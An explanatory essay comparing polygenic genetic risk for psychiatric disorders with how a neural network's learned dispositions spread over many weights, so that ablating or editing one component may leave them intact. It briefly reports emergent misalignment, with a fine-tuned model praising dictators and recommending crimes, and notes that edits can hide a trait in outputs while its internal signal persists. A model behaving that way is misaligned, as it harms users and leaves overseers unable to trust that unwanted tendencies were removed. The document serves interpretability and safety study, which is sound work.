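# Polygenic causation as a model for neural networks: why editing one component may not remove a learned disposition

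## Genetic variants, network weights and the question of where a disposition is held

Polygenic causation is the production of a trait by many genetic differences, each with a small effect. Human height arises this way, and so does much of the inherited risk for schizophrenia and depression. A treatment that cancelled the effect of one common risk variant would leave nearly all of a person's risk unchanged. The behaviour of a neural network, the kind of trained system behind AI chatbots, depends on billions of numbers set during training. When a model has an unwanted tendency, its developers would like to find the part responsible and change it. That may not work if the tendency is spread across many of those numbers, roughly as the inherited risk for depression is spread across many genetic variants.

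Researchers sometimes remove a component linked to an unwanted behaviour and find that the behaviour stays, which is the puzzle behind the comparison with genetics. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied a closely related case in four language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model towards answers people prefer, and it can make abusive text less likely. Lee and colleagues had earlier attributed that improvement to a few "toxic neurons" whose activity DPO reduces. Yang and colleagues took each model before DPO and changed only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, setting them to their post-DPO activity. If the earlier explanation were complete, this should have produced most of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while full DPO lowers it to 0.241. Across the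 four models, the 256 neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

### Variants, effect sizes and two kinds of disorder

Any two unrelated people share about 99.5% of their DNA, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's page *Genomic Variation Program*. A variant is a position in the genome where people differ. Some variants alter how the body works, while others have no biological effect.

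To find out which variants matter for a disorder, geneticists run a genome-wide association study. They read millions of variants in people with the disorder and people without it, then test the variants one at a time for a difference in frequency. Each test yields an effect size, a measure of how strongly the variant goes with the disorder. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual measure is the odds ratio. The odds of a disorder are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it, so if *p*₁ is the risk among people who carry the variant and *p*₀ the risk among those who do not,

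odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)].

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio of 3, the example in *Sample Size Calculation in Genetic Association Studies*, means triple the odds. If a disorder affects 1% of people without a given variant, an odds ratio of 3 would raise the risk for carriers to about 2.9%. *Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications* reports an average odds ratio of 1.06 for the common variants tied to schizophrenia, which would raise the same 1% risk to about 1.06%. For traits that vary by degree, such as height, geneticists measure a variant's effect size as the share of the variation between people that is associated with it.

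Huntington's disease, a fatal disorder of movement and thought, lies at the other extreme. It occurs when the DNA letters CAG repeat too many times in one gene, *HTT*, and inheriting one affected copy is enough. According to the review *Neurodegenerative Diseases*, people with 36 to 39 repeats may or may not fall ill, while 40 or more usually cause the disease, most often between the ages of 30 and 50. This single gene accounts better for who gets Huntington's than for when symptoms begin. Repeat length explains only around 50–70% of the variation in age at onset, according to *Beyond CAG Repeats*, and two people with the same number of repeats can develop symptoms decades apart. Genes involved in DNA repair account for part of the remaining variation.

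NHGRI's *Polygenic Trait* applies the word "polygenic" to any characteristic that two or more genes influence. Psychiatric geneticists usually mean something much stronger. In *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry*, "highly polygenic" means that risk comes from small and mainly additive effects of thousands of common variants, which are those with a frequency above 1%. Effects are additive when what one variant contributes does not depend on which others are present. On this account, people with a diagnosis tend to have more of the risk variants that everybody has some of, rather than a special mutation that everyone else lacks. Plomin and Vassos (2025), in *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics*, therefore speak of probabilistic propensities, where an earlier generation might have spoken of hard-wired programming.

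### Weights, activations and the parts of a network

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long chain of simple calculations on them, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The weights are numbers used in those calculations. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the weights start out random and that, trillions of times over, the model guesses the next word in a piece of text and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, and they change with every input. A request for a recipe and a request for a poem pass through the same weights but produce different activations.

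Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each word (or fragment of a word) has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model that Nadaf studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the list holds 5,120 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each layer adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words in the text. The rest of the layer, called the MLP, consists of thousands of neurons, and Yang and colleagues write its output as a plain sum:

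MLP(**x**) = *m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + … + *m*ₙ**v**ₙ, with *m*ᵢ = σ(**k**ᵢ · **x**).

Here **x** is the residual stream as it enters the MLP, **k**ᵢ and **v**ᵢ are lists of neuron *i*'s weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The activation *m*ᵢ tends to be larger when the stream matches **k**ᵢ more closely, and the larger it is, the more of **v**ᵢ the neuron adds to the stream. The 256 toxic neurons were the ones whose **v**ᵢ were closest in direction to a pattern that separates toxic from non-toxic text.

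Neurons are awkward units to treat as a network's genes, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an early statement of the programme of studying networks part by part, describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It proposes that the basic units are features, which are properties of the input that the network detects, and that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons' activations. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by having them share neurons and weights, provided that each feature is active only rarely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) finds no better candidate among the other parts that engineers build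 into networks, since attention heads also serve several purposes at once and some representations seem to span several layers.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that a weight has the advantage of describing the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where both appear. Superposition undermines this advantage too, since a single weight may serve many unrelated features. "Component" therefore has to remain a loose term. It can mean a weight, a neuron, a head, a layer or a direction, and the number of components that carry a behaviour may depend on which is meant.

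### Fine-tuning, ablation and weight editing

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and it can change every weight slightly. DPO is one form of fine-tuning. In the four models that Yang and colleagues examined, each neuron's **v**ᵢ before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 would mean no change of direction, yet toxicity scores fell by about half or more.

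Ablation is a test. A researcher cancels a component's contribution while the model runs and watches what happens to the output. For a neuron this can mean setting its activation to zero or to its average value. For a direction **d** of length one, it means subtracting from the residual stream whatever part of it lies along **d**:

**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **d**)**d**.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied this operation to a Llama model, using a direction that predicted which of two ways the model would respond to a prompt. Ablating this direction cut the natural rate of the behaviour by more than half, while removing a random direction of equal size changed nothing. The direction therefore mattered, but it did not account for everything, since a good part of the behaviour remained.

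A weight edit makes a lasting change to a trained network's stored numbers. The obvious way to plan one is to find where something is stored in the network and edit there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that plan on 652 facts that the model GPT-J could state correctly. To locate a fact, they scrambled the name of its subject in the prompt, restored the activations of a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Then they edited the model to give a false answer instead. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edit worked, and adding where the fact seemed to be stored raised the figure only to 94.8%. The edits mostly succeeded, but each targeted a single fact, which is narrower than a tendency that shows up across many topics.

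### What a disposition is and how researchers measure it

A disposition is a trained model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs, so a single rude reply does not establish one. An example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

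One way to measure a disposition is to give the model many prompts and count how often the behaviour appears. Nadaf adopted a protocol from Betley and colleagues in which a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance. A claim that an edit halved the rate therefore means little without the list of prompts.

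The alternative is to skip the counting and look at probabilities. For each prompt *q* the researcher fixes one bad answer *a*⁺ and one good answer *a*⁻ of similar length, and computes the margin

*M* = average of [log *p*(*a*⁺ | *q*) − log *p*(*a*⁻ | *q*)].

With natural logarithms, a margin of −2 on a single prompt means the bad answer is about 0.14 times as probable as the good one, and a margin of −5 means about 0.007 times. A sample of a few dozen replies might contain neither answer, so the margin can reveal shifts that a count would miss. However, the margin can rise when the good answer becomes less likely and the bad one's probability stays the same. It also covers only answers chosen beforehand, which the model might never give unprompted.

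The two measures can also disagree. Nadaf compared fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material. At the first training step, the insecure version pushed the margin further towards misalignment than the educational version did. After training, the judged rates did not clearly differ and, if anything, were higher for the educational versions (4.5 to 8.0%) than for the insecure ones (1.8 to 5.2%).

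### Four reasons why an edit can fail

If an edit leaves a disposition in place by one of these measures, the simplest explanation is that the edited component contributes only a small part of the behaviour, as a single risk variant does to schizophrenia, and that hundreds or thousands of other components contribute as well. If their effects add up, editing more of them would remove more of the behaviour. Removing the contributions of a hundred components that each account for half a per cent would remove half of it.

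Alternatively, the researcher may have edited the wrong kind of unit. If 10,000 neurons contribute equally to a direction, silencing a hundred of them removes 1% of the signal, while projecting out the direction removes all of it. The behaviour then looks polygenic at the level of neurons but has a single cause at the level of directions. Yang and colleagues' results may be an example. Subtracting one toxicity direction from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.335, whereas editing the 256 neurons lowered it only to 0.488. The comparison is not quite fair, because they could choose how strongly to subtract the direction, and doing so made the model worse at predicting text in general. Still, a small effect from editing neurons is poor evidence that the behaviour is diffuse in every description of the network.

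Other components may also take over when one is removed. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models with many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same thing, and cases of "self-repair", in which switching off one part changes how others behave. In such cases, a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence of what the component normally does. Ablating components together is more informative. If removing either A or B alone reduces the behaviour by 2% and removing both reduces it by 4%, the two look like small independent contributors. If removing both reduces it by 90%, each was compensating for the loss of the other. Other components can also take over more slowly, through further training. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that concepts pruned from a model came back after retraining, in neurons that had earlier captured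 similar concepts.

Finally, an edit may hide the behaviour without removing its cause, so that at first it seems to have worked. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, offers a parallel. As Plomin and Vassos note, a special diet begun early in life can reduce its effects, though the mutation remains. In models, visible behaviour and its internal trace can change by different amounts even without an edit. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through ten generations of language models, measuring it both by a keyword screen on the output and by a probe, a simple detector trained on activations. Between the first generation and the tenth, the visible behaviour dropped by 0.34 of the original teacher model's level, and the internal signal by only 0.11 to 0.18. Measuring the output alone would therefore have overestimated how much of the trait was gone.

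### Existing comparisons between genetics and networks

Little published work connects the two fields, and most of it addresses other questions. Kelemen and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Communications*, fitted neural networks to 28 human traits to improve genetic prediction. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* comes closer because it uses quantitative genetics to analyse a network, but that network has two layers and was trained on simulated genetic data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges models in family trees and tracks "traits" such as licence, language and task that pass from parent to child, but it does not examine the weights. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018) extends the idea of many small causes from genes to depression in general, with the sensible reservation that one cause, such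 as multiple sclerosis, can explain almost all of a few people's illness while explaining under 1% of the overall variation.

No published work appears to develop the comparison between polygenic traits and learned dispositions at length, so it has to draw on separate literatures in genetics and neural networks, which use different methods. Geneticists estimate a variant's effect by comparing many people who differ at that position in the genome. Neural network researchers can switch off a component and rerun the same prompt, which is a far more direct experiment, though often on a single model.

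## How risk for psychiatric disorders is spread across the genome

### The failure of candidate genes

Before geneticists could afford to read millions of variants at once, they tested individual genes that seemed likely to matter. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, so an obvious candidate for depression was the gene for the protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. By 2013, according to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link to the disorder, and a literature search returned more than 1,500 publications. Few groups agreed. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, covered 26 of the genes and gave a statistically significant result for seven. For schizophrenia, the 2005 review *The Genetics of Schizophrenia* listed 12 possible candidate genes and described the evidence for several as encouraging,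 though too weak to make any of them a clear cause.

Large samples later allowed a proper test. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) tested the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied at least ten times, using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. As a group, the 18 were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. The association was also no stronger in people exposed to particular environments. Such interactions had been a popular fallback hypothesis since Caspi and colleagues reported in 2003 that a variant of the serotonin transporter gene raised the risk of depression after stressful life events. *No Evidence That Schizophrenia Candidate Genes Are More Associated With Schizophrenia* (2017) found much the same for schizophrenia. A few candidate genes were associated with the disorder, but many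 genes that nobody had proposed showed stronger associations.

Some arithmetic helps explain the failure. Suppose a variant has an odds ratio of 1.06 and half of all copies of the relevant stretch of DNA carry it. In a study with *N* patients and *N* controls, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is about √(4/*N*), or 0.089 for 500 patients and 500 controls. The true value is ln 1.06, or 0.058. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the observed odds ratio would have to be 1.19 or more. That would happen a little under one time in ten. The published effect would then be at least three times the true value on the log scale, and a second study of the same size would probably fail to replicate the result.

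Besides low power, *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* cites selective reporting of positive results and population stratification as problems. Population stratification arises when patients and controls differ in ancestry. Any variant that is more common among people of the patients' ancestry will then seem to be associated with the disorder.

### Genome-wide studies of schizophrenia

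Researchers running a genome-wide association study don't have to guess which genes matter, but they must use a much stricter significance threshold. A million independent comparisons at the 5% level would yield about 50,000 false positives, so geneticists require a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. At that threshold, a study would need roughly 47,000 patients and as many controls to have an 80% chance of detecting the variant in the example above.

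Research groups pooled their data in the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium because no single university could recruit enough people. Its 2022 study of schizophrenia, which remains the usual reference point, compared 76,755 people who had the disorder with 243,649 who did not. It found 287 loci, or stretches of the genome, associated with the disorder. Geneticists report loci because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible. Nakamura and Takata (2023), in *The molecular pathology of schizophrenia*, note that 206 of the 287 loci contain at least two genes and 108 at least five. The largest odds ratio for any common variant was 1.23.

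*Genomic findings in schizophrenia and their implications* reports that the loci together explain only 2–3% of the variance in liability, or about 0.01% per locus. Liability is the unobserved total of everything that makes a person more or less prone to the disorder. When the consortium's analysts included all the common variants they had measured, the great majority of which had not reached significance, the share rose to 24%. Most of the variance explained by common variants therefore comes from variants that are individually too weak for even this study to identify.

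Studies of twins suggest that inherited differences account for 60–80% of the variance in risk, much more than the measured variants explain. *Genomic findings* attributes part of this gap to kinds of variant that current methods measure poorly, such as long repetitive sequences. It adds that the twin estimates may be too high, for instance because some variants interact or because twins share more of their environment than the calculation assumes.

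Most participants in such studies have had European ancestry. Bigdeli, Chatzinakos and colleagues (2026), in *Biological insights into schizophrenia from ancestrally diverse populations*, used the health records and DNA of American veterans to study people of African ancestry, and added more than 100 loci to the list. A 2024 version of the work, *Biological Insights from Schizophrenia-associated Loci in Ancestral Populations*, compared people of African and European ancestry. Common variants explained 18.3% of the variance in liability in both groups, but the effects of individual variants matched much less well. For variants that stood out in earlier European data, the correlation with effects was 0.81 in a new European sample and 0.21 in people of African ancestry. The lower figure probably understates how much the groups share, because the African-ancestry sample was much smaller, which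 makes its estimates noisier, and because the groups differ in which variants people inherit together. Mount Sinai's *Largest Genetic Study of Schizophrenia and African Ancestry Reveals Shared Biology* summarises the 2026 paper as showing that different variants tend to disrupt the same genes and brain cells.

### The liability threshold model

A person either has a diagnosis or does not, yet thousands of small effects should produce a smooth range of risk. Geneticists reconcile the two with the liability threshold model, which Douglas Falconer developed for human disease in 1965 and Irving Gottesman and James Shields applied to schizophrenia two years later. It assigns each person a liability

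*L* = *G* + *E*, with *G* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₘ*x*ₘ.

Here *x*ᵢ is the number of copies of risk variant *i* that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), *β*ᵢ is the effect of each copy, and *E* is everything else, including birth complications and luck. Because *L* is a sum of many small independent terms, it follows a bell curve across the population. By convention its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The disorder appears in people whose liability *L* exceeds a threshold *T*.

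Prevalence fixes the threshold. If a share *K* of the population has the disorder, then *T* must cut off exactly that share of the bell curve:

*K* = 1 − Φ(*T*), so *T* = Φ⁻¹(1 − *K*),

where Φ(*T*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *T*. Schizophrenia affects about 1% of people, which puts its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. For a disorder that affects 15% of people, the threshold is only 1.04. Heritability, on this model, is the variance of *G* as a share of the variance of *L*.

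Equal increases in liability produce unequal increases in risk. If everyone's liability rose by one standard deviation, the prevalence of schizophrenia would rise from 1% to about 9%, and a second increase of the same size would take it to about 37%. A variant with an odds ratio of 1.06 raises its carriers' liability by only about 0.02 standard deviations, which almost nobody would notice. A language model's disposition could work the same way. If a bad answer appears only when some internal total passes a cutoff, many small changes to the total may barely change the number of bad answers.

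Researchers cannot measure liability directly, so they approximate its genetic part with a polygenic score, which adds up a person's risk variants and weights each by its estimated effect. For schizophrenia, the score captures about 8% of the variance in liability among people of European ancestry, but only 1.5% among African Americans. *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry* reports a large Danish register study in which 1.4% of people in the lowest fifth of scores developed schizophrenia, compared with 3.3% in the highest fifth. For depression severe enough to need specialist care, the figures were 3% and 8%. The scores help predict who will become ill, but most people with a high score never do.

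The sharp threshold is a simplification. *Genomic findings* acknowledges that schizophrenia has indistinct boundaries with both wellness and other disorders. A different diagnostic rule would move *T* and change some people's diagnoses without changing anyone's liability.

### Estimating how many variants contribute

The 287 significant loci give a rough minimum for the total number involved. If they explain 2–3% of the variance and all common variants together explain 24%, then between about 2,300 and 3,400 loci of the same average strength would be needed to explain the full 24%. The real number must be higher because the undiscovered loci are weaker, since otherwise the study would have detected more of them.

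To do better, statisticians use the whole distribution of results and not only the significant ones. If no variant had any effect, the estimates would scatter around zero by an amount that depends only on sample size. Any extra scatter has to come from real effects. The method of Nishino, Kochi and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Semi-parametric Hierarchical Mixture Models*, treats each estimated effect as a true effect plus noise:

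*β̂*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ + noise, where *β*ᵢ = 0 with probability 1 − π, and otherwise *β*ᵢ comes from a distribution *g*.

Nishino and colleagues first thinned the data so that the remaining variants were nearly independent. A computer then searched for the values of π (the share of variants with a real association) and *g* that best reproduced the data. Their estimates differ widely between diseases.

| Disease | Share of variants associated with it | Variance in liability they explain |
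|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis, Asian sample | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis, European sample | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Coronary artery disease, first dataset | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Coronary artery disease, second dataset | 26.1% | 22.2% |
| Bipolar disorder | 39.6% | 50.0% |
| Schizophrenia | 43.0% | 40.2% |

By this estimate, more than two in five of the variants tested have some association with schizophrenia, and most of these have an odds ratio within 1.03. The contrast with rheumatoid arthritis is even greater than the table shows, because Nishino and colleagues left out a region of chromosome 6 that is dense with immune genes and explains about 12% of the variance in liability to the disease.

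Other methods give different totals for schizophrenia. Nishino and colleagues cite one estimate of 8,300 independent variants and another of more than 20,000, while *Genomic findings* treats about 10,000 as a lower bound. Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A variant with no effect of its own can show an association because people inherit it along with one that does have an effect, and two causal variants that sit close together can look like one. The rest arises because very small effects are hard to distinguish from none. Models with 8,000 weak variants and 20,000 even weaker ones can predict almost the same data, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of *g*. The finding that schizophrenia is far more polygenic than arthritis is therefore better supported than any particular count.

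Researchers are less certain why psychiatric disorders are so polygenic. The brain depends on a very large number of genes, many of them active during its development, so small changes in many different genes could affect risk. The way these disorders are diagnosed may also contribute. Psychiatrists define them by symptoms, and two people with the same diagnosis may have different biological causes. A study that groups them together will pick up the variants involved in every cause. Neither explanation accounts for how a variant in a gene with no obvious connection to the brain could affect the risk of schizophrenia.

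### The omnigenic model and its critics

Boyle, Li and Pritchard offered an answer in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (2017). They began by observing that associations appear across almost the whole genome. They estimated that most common variants have some association with height, and cited work suggesting that at least 71% of the million-letter segments of the genome contribute to schizophrenia. They thought it unlikely that so much of the genome was directly involved in either. Their proposal, the omnigenic model, has four steps.

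1. A modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. In a disorder of signalling between nerve cells, these might be the genes for the receptors that receive the signals.
2. Genes regulate one another. The product of one gene raises or lowers the activity of others, which affect others in turn, and these networks are so densely connected that nearly every gene active in the relevant cells is only a few steps away from a core gene.
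3. A variant near one of the other genes, which the model calls peripheral, changes that gene's activity. The change passes through the network and slightly alters the activity of core genes.
4. Peripheral genes greatly outnumber core genes, so their tiny indirect effects add up to most of the heritability.

The fourth step is a claim about totals, and it is not obviously true, since indirect effects might be so weak that even thousands of them came to little. Liu, Li and Pritchard addressed this in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (2019). Their argument turns on whether the same peripheral genes influence many core genes in the same direction. Imagine 100 core genes with equal effects on a trait, and suppose that 30% of the heritable variation in each one's activity comes from variants nearby and 70% from peripheral genes elsewhere. If the indirect influences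 on different core genes are unrelated, peripheral genes account for 70% of the trait's genetic variance. If those influences have a correlation of only 0.1, they reinforce one another. The variance of a sum of 100 quantities, each with variance *v* and pairwise correlation *r*, is

100*v* + 9,900*rv*,

which equals 100*v* when *r* is 0 and 1,090*v* when *r* is 0.1. The share due to peripheral genes then rises to about 96%. A small amount of shared regulation is enough to make the core genes' own variants almost invisible in the total.

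The genome-wide results for schizophrenia fit this picture in some respects. The 2022 study identified 120 genes as likely causes, but only 16 of them were chosen because of variants that alter the protein. This suggests that most common risk variants change how much of a protein a cell makes, and when. Associations lie near a huge number of genes but are concentrated around those active in neurons, especially at synapses, where neurons exchange signals.

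In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018), Wray and colleagues accept that common diseases are highly polygenic but doubt that each has a small set of core genes behind it, and they warn against designing research around finding such genes. They argue that polygenicity is expected in robust biological systems with many backup mechanisms, where many different combinations of small faults can cause illness. If they are right, two patients might share no important fault, and tracing the network inwards from the peripheral genes would not lead to a common centre.

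The dispute is hard to settle because individual indirect effects are so small that detecting them requires very large samples of gene activity in the right type of cell. There is also no agreed test for whether a gene is core. For example, damaging mutations in *SETD1A* greatly raise the risk of schizophrenia, which suggests that it is a core gene, but its protein helps control how accessible other genes are, which is a typical peripheral role. Researchers could classify it as a peripheral gene with unusually many targets, but then a large effect would no longer identify a core gene, and they would lose one of the few ways to test the model.

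### Rare variants with large effects

*SETD1A* is one of a few exceptions to the rule of tiny effects. Genome-wide studies of common variants miss mutations that only a handful of people carry, so finding those requires sequencing the protein-coding parts of the genome in full. The SCHEMA consortium did this in 24,248 people with schizophrenia, 97,322 controls and 3,402 families. Each mutation was too rare to test individually, so the researchers counted all the damaging mutations in each gene. Ten genes had a clear excess among patients. The odds ratio was above 10 in six of them, though these estimates are very uncertain because the counts are small. For *GRIN2A*, which encodes part of a receptor at synapses, Nakamura and Takata give an odds ratio of 24, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 221.

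*GRIN2A* also appears among the 287 common loci, where its variant has an odds ratio of 0.95. Variants of the same gene can therefore have a negligible effect on risk or a very large one, depending on whether they slightly adjust the gene's activity or disable one copy of it. A common variant's small effect is no evidence that the gene is unimportant. This complicates the comparison with neural networks, because ablating a component is much more like disabling a gene than like carrying a common variant of it.

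The other large effects come from copy-number variants, in which a person lacks a stretch of DNA or has an extra copy of it. Geneticists have linked 12 of these variants to schizophrenia, with estimated odds ratios from 1.8 to 81. Eleven of them affect several genes. The best known is a deletion at position 22q11.2 on chromosome 22. One large study found it in 64 of 21,094 patients and in 1 of 20,227 controls.

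Even with this deletion, about 75% of carriers never develop schizophrenia. Under the threshold model, if 25% of carriers fall ill, compared with 1% of people in general, the deletion must raise average liability by about 1.65 standard deviations, or some 75 times as much as a typical common risk variant. Carriers still differ in everything else that contributes to liability. Those with higher polygenic scores for schizophrenia are more likely to develop psychosis, as one would expect if the deletion and the common variants add to the same total.

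Rare variants can have large effects on the people who carry them, but they explain little of the variation in risk across the population. *The potential for genomics* reports that researchers find a rare variant in about 6% of patients with schizophrenia, compared with 14% of those with autism and 30–50% of those with intellectual disability. Rare coding mutations account for about 2% of the variance in liability to schizophrenia, and large copy-number variants perhaps for a similar amount. A variant's contribution to the variance depends on its frequency as well as its effect. If one person in 4,000 carries the 22q11.2 deletion, it explains about 0.07% of the variance, no more than several ordinary common loci do together. Schizophrenia is therefore polygenic across the population, but not necessarily in every patient.

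### How selection limits effect size

No common variant has anything like the effect of the 22q11.2 deletion, and natural selection is the likely reason. People with schizophrenia have fewer children on average, so a variant that greatly raises the risk of the disorder reaches fewer people in the next generation. New mutations keep replacing the copies that are lost. For a harmful variant whose carriers have a fraction *s* fewer children, the two processes balance at a frequency of about

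*q* ≈ μ / *s*,

where μ is the rate at which new mutations of that kind arise. Suppose that damaging mutations in a gene appear once in every 100,000 copies passed on. If carriers have half as many children as other people, the mutations will stay at about 1 copy in 50,000. If carriers have only 0.1% fewer children, the balance lies at about 1 copy in 100. With still weaker effects, selection hardly operates, and a variant can become common by chance.

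Two observations about schizophrenia support this account. New copy-number variants, which neither parent carries, are significantly more common in patients than in controls. Common risk variants also tend to lie near genes in which people rarely carry disabling mutations, a sign that selection has long been removing such mutations. By contrast, selection against the fatal mutation that causes Huntington's disease is relatively weak, because symptoms usually begin after many carriers have had children.

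O'Connor and colleagues, in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* (2019), proposed that a trait may depend heavily on relatively few genes even when its heritability looks evenly spread across the genome. In their account, selection removes variants with large effects on the critical genes, so the variants that remain common have weak effects and are spread over thousands of less critical places as well. They called this flattening. Across 33 traits, they found that heritability was about four times more evenly spread among common variants than among less frequent ones, which selection has had less time to act on. Their modelling suggested that without selection the traits would be less polygenic by orders of magnitude.

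If flattening is a large part of the explanation, genome-wide studies show how the surviving differences between people are distributed but are a poor guide to how the underlying biology is organised. Flattening is compatible with the omnigenic model, since regulatory networks could carry the weak effects that selection leaves behind. But the omnigenic model explains polygenicity by how the cell's regulatory networks are connected, whereas O'Connor and colleagues attribute much of it to evolutionary history. It is far from clear that training a neural network involves anything equivalent to that history.

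### What fourteen disorders have in common

In *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders*, Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,056,201 cases to examine whether thousands of variants affect each disorder separately or the same variants affect several disorders. They started from genetic correlations, which measure how closely the effects of variants on one disorder match their effects on another. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is around 0.7.

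They then asked whether a few unobserved factors could reproduce the whole table of correlations. In its simplest form the model splits the genetic liability to disorder *k* into a shared part and a part of its own:

*G*ₖ = *λ*ₖ*F* + *U*ₖ.

The loading *λ*ₖ measures how strongly the disorder depends on the factor *F*. When all variances are scaled to 1, the factor explains *λ*ₖ² of the disorder's genetic variance. If two disorders each had a loading of 0.8, the factor would explain 64% of the genetic variance in each, and their genetic correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

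Five genetic factors fitted the data well. One covers schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and another covers depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. The other three cover compulsive disorders, neurodevelopmental disorders such as autism and ADHD, and substance use. On average, the factors explained about 66% of a disorder's genetic variance, but they left 87% unexplained for Tourette's syndrome, the main outlier. Grotzinger and colleagues also identified 238 loci associated with at least one factor.

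The researchers compared 75 pairs of disorders, looking for variants that were more frequent in people with one disorder than in people with the other. They found 412 differences, more than 99% of which were between disorders that belong to different factors. Within a factor, common variants barely distinguish one diagnosis from another.

So a very large number of causes can have effects that vary along only a few dimensions. Each factor is a summary of correlations and need not correspond to a thing in the brain through which the variants act. The correlations may also arise because having one disorder raises the risk of another, because clinicians confuse two diagnoses, or because people prone to different disorders tend to have children together. Grotzinger and colleagues argue that neither of the last two effects is large enough to account for the overlap. They restricted most of the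 analysis to people of European-like ancestry, so the five factors may not describe everyone.

They also tried adding a single general factor above the five, representing a tendency towards mental illness of any kind. It fitted reasonably well, but 117 loci had effects that clearly departed from it, compared with 33 for the five factors. Some of the clearest departures involved substance use, where, unusually for psychiatric genetics, the variants can be linked directly to a recognisable part of the mechanism. Those for alcohol-use disorder were in genes for enzymes that break down alcohol, and those for nicotine dependence were in a cluster of genes for the receptors to which nicotine binds.

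## The view that a disposition is spread thinly over many weights

### How training spreads a change

Whether or not training involves anything like natural selection against large effects, it gives a separate reason to expect many small causes. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a batch of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, computes for each weight *w*ᵢ how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. This rate is the weight's gradient, *g*ᵢ. Every weight then moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

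Δ*w*ᵢ = −*η* *g*ᵢ,

where the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss falls by about

*η*(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*ₙ²).

During training, every weight that can help reduce the loss moves. A weight with twice the influence of another moves twice as far and contributes four times as much to the improvement. The loss depends only on the model's output, so nothing rewards keeping a behaviour in one place.

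Suppose that a million weights have equal influence on some behaviour. To change the behaviour by a given amount, one weight alone might have to move by a full unit. If all the weights move equally instead, each moves by a millionth of a unit, and the total distance (the square root of the summed squares) is a thousand times shorter. Restoring a thousand of the weights to their old values would then undo 0.1% of the change.

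Most language models are trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step according to its recent gradients. As Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, stable training with Adam tends to move each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Weights with little influence therefore move almost as far as those with a lot of influence. Miahi and Belilovsky also found that, in models learning to solve mathematics problems, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step.

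Researchers who want compact mechanisms have to train for them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites work by Gao and colleagues, who trained transformers with most weights constrained to be zero. The sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable.

### Superposition and interference weights

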